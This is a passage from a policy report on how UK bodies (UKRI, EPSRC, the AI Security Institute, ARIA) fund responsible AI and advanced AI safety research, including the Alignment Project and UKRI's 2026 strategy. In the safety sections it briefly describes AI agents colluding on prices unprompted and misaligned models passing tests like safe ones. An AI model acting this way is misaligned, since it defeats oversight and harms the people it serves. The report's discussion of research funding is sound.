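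The two projects are less alike than their similar names suggest. PROBabLE Futures uses "probabilistic AI" for almost any tool that learns from data, including facial recognition and chatbots, because such tools usually work with probabilities internally. In their summary *ProbAI* (2024), the hub's researchers use the term more strictly, for methods with built-in measures of uncertainty. A face recognition system could easily meet the police project's definition and fall well short of the hub's.

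There is no clear sign that the two sides exchange work. The ProbAI Hub newsletter reports an event with the Natural Environment Research Council, another part of UKRI, and plans for one with the two other foundations hubs, but nothing with RAI UK or PROBabLE Futures. The nearest thing to a connection is a grant from ProbAI's networking fund to a Northumbria researcher for a project on combining data in a type of statistical model. Researchers can talk without announcing it, though, and Cambridge belongs to both consortia.

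ProbAI has reached users outside mathematics. More than 90 people attended its environmental event in October 2025, including staff from the Met Office and JBA Risk Management. Police officers and magistrates may need such an event more than forecasters, who have long experience of explaining uncertainty to the public.

### Coordination and the national symposium

In its grant summary, University of Southampton's *AI UK*, the RAI UK team promised to "coordinate the UK's AI research networks and programmes" and named the hubs among those it would work with. UKRI announced the award almost eight months before it announced the hubs, so the hubs probably did not exist when the team made this promise.

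The hubs took on no equivalent duty. EPSRC expected them to work with one another and to develop links with the Alan Turing Institute, but it could not name RAI UK in calls that it had opened before choosing the consortium. EPSRC also funds the hubs directly, so RAI UK can invite them to take part in its activities but can't require them to.

RAI UK has had some success with invitations. Its website carries introductions to several hubs by senior researchers, such as *Professor Sidharth (Sid) Jaggi introducing Information theory for distributed AI (INFORMED-AI) hub*. Its biggest joint effort with the hubs is the UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS), which it first organised in September 2025 with AI4CI and the National Edge AI Hub. Northumbria University's *UK Research and Innovation Partners Deliver UK AI Research Symposium* puts attendance at up to 350 people from 59 institutions, and calls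 it the first event to bring together AI researchers from a variety of disciplines. AI conferences have done that for decades, so it was more plausibly the first general meeting of researchers funded by UKRI to work on AI. To limit demand, the organisers accepted contributions only from people whom UKRI funded directly, according to UKAIRS's *UK AI Research Symposium*.

The symposium, which the other hubs supported, gave the two sides a chance to meet, and PROBabLE Futures presented its map of police tools there. Speakers differed in what they wanted from AI research. James Dracott, EPSRC's deputy director responsible for AI, praised the research for "driving AI adoption to improve people's lives". Oswald wanted people to ask "whether we should use AI, not just whether we can".

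The second symposium took place in Edinburgh on 24 and 25 November 2026. This time APRIL, the electronics hub, hosted it with the university's Generative AI Lab, and UKAIRS lists RAI UK as one of several partners. It is a good sign that a hub with no special brief for ethics hosted the event. The organisers opened it to researchers at any institution eligible for UKRI funding. UKAIRS's *Call for Submissions* has six themes, and responsible and ethical AI is one of ten topics under the theme "Synergistic Human-AI Collaboration".

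The UKAIRS timetable kept people in their own fields, perhaps more than the organisers intended. In the programme, the session on responsible AI, ethics and governance clashed with sessions on biomedical AI and on the natural sciences, so a chemist from AIchemy who went to hear other chemists would have missed it. Parallel sessions are normal at conferences, but the posters were divided in much the same way. UKAIRS's *Poster Sessions* lists most of the science, health and engineering posters on the first day and most of those on people and AI on the second. A few posters combined the two, including one on a responsible AI framework for a wearable sensor that estimates the forces on a person's body.

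Everyone could attend the two large panels on the second day, one on new research laboratories and the other on the wider AI community. UKAIRS's *Main Auditorium Sessions* lists the speakers. EPSRC's deputy director for AI chaired the panel on laboratories. David Barber, who directs the generative models hub, was on that panel to represent a new lab that "aims to create new Frontier Model capabilities". AHRC's head of AI chaired the community panel. Its speakers came from BRAID, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and none of their biographies mentions a hub.

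## Who funds the safety of advanced AI, and what does UKRI's 2026 strategy change?

The hubs, RAI UK and BRAID do little work on the most severe harms that highly capable AI might cause. Advanced AI safety, the field that studies those harms, is mainly concerned with misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and misuse, where people use a capable system for something like a cyber-attack. The government gave the lead on both to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in DSIT rather than UKRI. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

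UKRI funds some work on the safety of advanced AI and has lent reviewers to AISI. It also funds two schemes that ministers announced with the hubs in February 2024. Both schemes' descriptions use the words "responsible" and "trustworthy", so they are easy to mistake for AISI's kind of safety research.

### Trustworthy AI for business, and a partnership with the United States

The larger scheme gives £19 million to 21 business projects. Innovate UK runs it through BridgeAI, its programme to help firms adopt AI. According to UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI*, more than 116 businesses and research organisations take part, and they get training and expert advice as well as money. UKRI wanted the projects to speed up the use of AI and raise productivity.

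Judging by their titles, about eight of the 21 projects deal with faults in AI itself. Algomo works on stopping customer service chatbots from making things up, Wyser on bias in speech recognition, and Aival on software that lets hospital staff test commercial radiology AI. Most of the others seem to be products whose makers want customers to trust them, such as an assistant for interior designers and a recommendation system for saving energy. Some of this money probably does reduce harm, since hospitals are better off if they can check their own radiology software. But none of the titles suggests work on misalignment, and Innovate UK chose the projects to get AI into use.

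The other scheme is EPSRC's £9 million research partnership with the United States. It covers both safer, more trustworthy AI and the use of AI in science. UKRI hoped that a shared understanding of the technology would help governments agree on international rules. It did not say how much of the money would go to each subject.

### Grants for society's resilience

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened in October 2024. It offered up to £200,000 per project, less than a quarter of the average BridgeAI award. The first phase was worth £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*.

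UKRI handled most of the selection. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes a process led by EPSRC and Innovate UK, in which more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then scored those for merit and likely impact, and AISI picked the final 20. AISI also kept control of what the money was for. Using UKRI was sensible because it has long experience of running competitions and AISI had never run one.

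The AI Security Institute defines "systemic" safety as dealing with the social risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". It gives cyber-attacks as an example. A model evaluator tests whether an AI system could help someone attack a power grid, while a systemic safety researcher studies how easily the grid would fail and how to strengthen it.

Most of the 20 projects fit that description. Researchers at the Health and Safety Executive are studying AI in high-hazard industries, and Carl Macrae at Nottingham is working out how organisations should investigate and learn from AI incidents. Other teams are studying disinformation during security emergencies, AI in judicial decisions, and software that can work out where somebody took a photograph. Several of these projects would fit easily in RAI UK.

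A few projects study the behaviour of models more directly. Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are testing AI agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Yali Du at King's College London is evaluating whether groups of AI agents cooperate. This matters because agents that are harmless individually might still collude, for instance on prices, even if nobody designed them to.

Two hub directors are among the winners. Themis Prodromakis, who runs the electronics hub APRIL, co-leads a project on an AI guide for investment strategies. Michael Bronstein of the Erlangen AI Hub co-leads one on AI agents that judge whether information is true. Newton's Tree, a company with a BridgeAI project on monitoring AI, also won a grant to study the oversight of language models in clinics. The awards fund separate projects, not the hubs, but they suggest that it is easier for researchers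 to work across funding categories than for money to be moved between them.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project funds research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under human control as they become more capable. AISI runs the project with money from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million in July 2025 and listed UKRI among the original backers, along with Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a separate British public body that funds high-risk research.

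By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of that, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

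UKRI does take part, but the announcements include the amount of OpenAI's contribution and not UKRI's. Even if UKRI had paid all of the original £15 million, that would be less than a fifth of what EPSRC gave the hubs, and UKRI had eight other named backers to share the cost with.

Some of the research looks much like the mathematical work at the ProbAI and Erlangen hubs. Developers train a model with an algorithm called an optimiser, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Many different settings of these numbers can fit the training data about equally well, and it is hard to predict which of them an optimiser will reach. Two models could therefore score the same in testing but behave differently in a new situation. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing an optimiser whose results should follow a known probability distribution. They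 want to know whether it can steer training towards aligned solutions, including complex ones that an ordinary optimiser might pass over for something simpler and misaligned.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, has a grant for a different approach. One component of its system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals.

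No hub is among the fund's named backers, and none leads any of the three projects that AISI described in detail. Those projects belong to LawZero, to economists at Yale and MIT, and to Stanford. Hub researchers could still be among the other 57 teams.

The fund's future is less certain than its growth suggests. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) now says on its page *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. Its *Grants* page describes one such scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and pays up to £200,000 for work on problems such as misuse and attacks on AI safeguards. AISI staff help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and AISI aims to decide within four weeks of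 a full application.

### Safety money outside UKRI

The government funds advanced AI safety mainly through bodies other than UKRI. DSIT allocated £66 million to AISI for 2025/26, which is more than the hubs, RAI UK and BRAID together receive in a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury added £120 million for AISI, one and a half times the hubs' entire grant, and £165 million for protection against biological threats, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). ARIA has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, and nine of the programme's teams are developing mathematical methods to give AI systems numerical safety guarantees (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

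AISI is well suited to much of this work. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading companies' models, which few university groups could match. Ministers can also direct it quickly when a new threat appears, whereas UKRI normally funds research through open competitions that take months.

Academics who want to study alignment depend heavily on whether AISI has a fund open. A five-year hub can employ people, build expertise and survive a change in an institute's priorities. UKRI has not created one for advanced AI safety. It could create one without duplicating AISI's work, because much of the theory behind alignment doesn't require confidential access to models.

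### The strategy of February 2026

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026, with £1.6 billion for AI over the four years to 2030. UKRI calls this its biggest single area of investment for the period. The sum is about twelve times the combined budgets of the hubs, RAI UK and BRAID, though it includes work UKRI does for DSIT, according to National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy*.

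In the strategy's foreword, Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC and is responsible for AI across UKRI, says that UKRI must "understand and take account of" issues including alignment and malicious use. This is a change from the hub calls, whose ethical terms covered bias, privacy and security but not alignment. However, the six priorities that follow, which set out what UKRI will fund, mention neither alignment nor malicious use.

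One of the six priorities is responsible and trustworthy AI. UKRI promises technical research on assurance (checking that a system meets its requirements), safety, explainability and bias, along with research on the social side of deployment. By 2031 it wants to see "validated, assured systems operating in regulated sectors". It also plans to bring researchers, regulators and users of AI together in the same funding programmes. If UKRI does this, it will be a real change from the 2022 model, in which the hubs had no duty to regulators.

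UKRI also says it will help the projects it funds develop AI responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate". The word "mandated" implies that UKRI, rather than the hubs, would decide what is appropriate. But the strategy contains no test for when a mandate is appropriate and no penalty for ignoring one, so the phrase could cover every AI grant or hardly any.

The technology priority may matter more. UKRI wants Britain to lead the world in five kinds of AI, and two of them have an obvious connection with safety. Explainable systems let people find out why they produced a result, and human-in-the-loop systems let a person check or overrule them. In 2022 EPSRC put most such work under a separate heading for trustworthy AI. UKRI now treats it as part of making good technology, with access to the larger technology budget. The other three kinds are edge AI, sustainable AI and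 agentic AI, which carries out tasks with less supervision. More capable agents are harder to oversee, so progress on agentic AI could make it more difficult to keep a human in the loop.

When UKRI announced the strategy, it listed up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for computing and £36 million for a supercomputer at Cambridge, all of which it had announced before. It gave no sum for responsible AI.

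The strategy also promised a delivery plan "shortly". In July UKRI (2026) issued a plan for the whole organisation, with a passage on AI. Under responsible AI, the passage lists training for small firms through BRAID, and studies and international partnerships to help Britain shape global standards. It gives no funding figures for this work or for the other five priorities, but it sets numerical targets for two of those five. At least 90 per cent of UKRI's postgraduate students are to have access to AI training, and UKRI is to deliver at least four new supercomputing services. Responsible AI has no equivalent target, so it will be hard to tell in 2027 whether UKRI has done what it planned.

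### Two laboratories and a pilot

Two funding decisions since February are better evidence of how UKRI is applying the strategy. The first, which the government announced on 23 June 2026 in *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, funds two research laboratories. They share up to £60 million over six years, whereas EPSRC had planned a single lab with £40 million.

David Barber of the generative models hub leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which will design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Barber wants to fix basic problems such as wrong answers, and to reduce Britain's dependence on a few suppliers. Jakob Foerster at Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which is looking for ways for AI to learn more efficiently and adapt to new situations. Foerster hopes the results will be "better aligned with human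 needs", but the main aims of both labs are capability, cost and wider use.

In UKRI's call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC set almost the same terms on responsible innovation, ethics and equality as it had for the hubs. It left the research agenda open, apart from asking for new fundamental work that commercial labs were not pursuing. A team could have met that condition with a bid on alignment theory, but EPSRC did not encourage one.

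EPSRC wants the labs to make their data, code and implementation "as open as possible". Open models are cheaper, and outside researchers can inspect them. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, which makes malicious use, one of the dangers in Deane's foreword, harder to stop. The terms do not settle how to weigh this risk against the benefits of openness. The risk from these two labs is probably small for now, because £60 million over six years is far less than the leading companies spend, but it will grow if the labs succeed in making powerful AI cheap to run.

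EPSRC split the funding into two stages, an initial research grant of up to £6 million for 18 months and a main five-year award, with a review between them. The call scheduled the results of that review for the start of February 2027. EPSRC could still make a plan for handling misuse or for safety research a condition of the second stage. It could not easily add such a condition for the hubs once their grants had begun.

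UKRI's second, more encouraging decision was to offer up to £10 million over two years for speculative research on explainable AI. The call, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, closed on 20 October 2026, and work starts in February 2027. Each project can receive up to £482,000, so the money would fund about 20 projects at that maximum.

UKRI's examples of suitable topics include mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. This is a central subject in advanced AI safety because a misaligned model might give the same test answers as a safe one, and only examining its internal workings would then tell them apart. UKRI also lists research on the chains of reasoning that AI systems write out before they answer, and on measuring uncertainty, which is ProbAI's speciality. It does not mention misalignment, and instead justifies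 the call by arguing that worries about transparency, safety and bias have become barriers to the use of AI, and that explainable systems could open new markets. Researchers with safety or commercial motives could both apply, and might well propose the same experiments.

Ethics also has a firmer place than it had in the hub calls. It is one of five assessment areas, with its own question, and applicants must consider misuse and accidental harm. The effect depends on who assesses the bids. Applicants score one another's bids, and UKRI ruled out projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics, so the people marking the ethics answers will mostly be technical researchers competing for the same money. Specialists in responsible AI can join a team, but they can't lead a project on, for example, what patients need from an AI system's explanation unless most of the project is technical.

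On this evidence, UKRI has moved one safety subject into its mainstream technology funding as a modest pilot. The two labs will receive about twice as much per year as all the explainability projects combined. Social research on AI is still funded through other programmes.

### Assessments from outside

Most outside commentary concerns one part of this spending, the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* welcomed it as a meaningful addition to the field. The article estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work and the main funder of Transformer itself, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. £15 million was a large sum by that standard, but the comparison also reflects how little money the field had.

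Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" when the fund opened. The nearest thing to a UKRI answer is Deane's statement in the same announcement that EPSRC was dedicated to research that "underpins AI safety" and that working with AISI would make the national effort more coherent. She defended dividing the work between the two bodies but left open whether EPSRC's own share is large enough.

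The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, calculates that AI's share of UKRI's money for government priorities will rise from 15 per cent in 2026-27 to 32 per cent in 2029-30. These figures compare AI with other sectors and do not separate safety from capability, but they show how quickly AI funding is growing. If UKRI keeps spending on responsible AI at its present level, that work will become a much smaller part of the AI total.

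The most direct evidence on UKRI's own projects comes from *Shaping responsible innovation through AI* (Chen, Acur and colleagues, 2026), which examined 3,287 social science projects that involve AI. It found that concerns such as privacy, transparency and fairness were becoming more visible but remained "unevenly embedded". The study did not set out to assess the hubs, so its findings can't be applied to them, and it did not measure work on advanced AI safety.

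Chen and colleagues propose that UKRI evaluate responsible AI throughout a project, against six principles that include anticipating harm and responding to what researchers learn. At present UKRI does most of its checking before it makes an award. The Economic and Social Research Council, which is part of UKRI, funded the study. The study came out in late September 2026, so UKRI has had little time to act on it.
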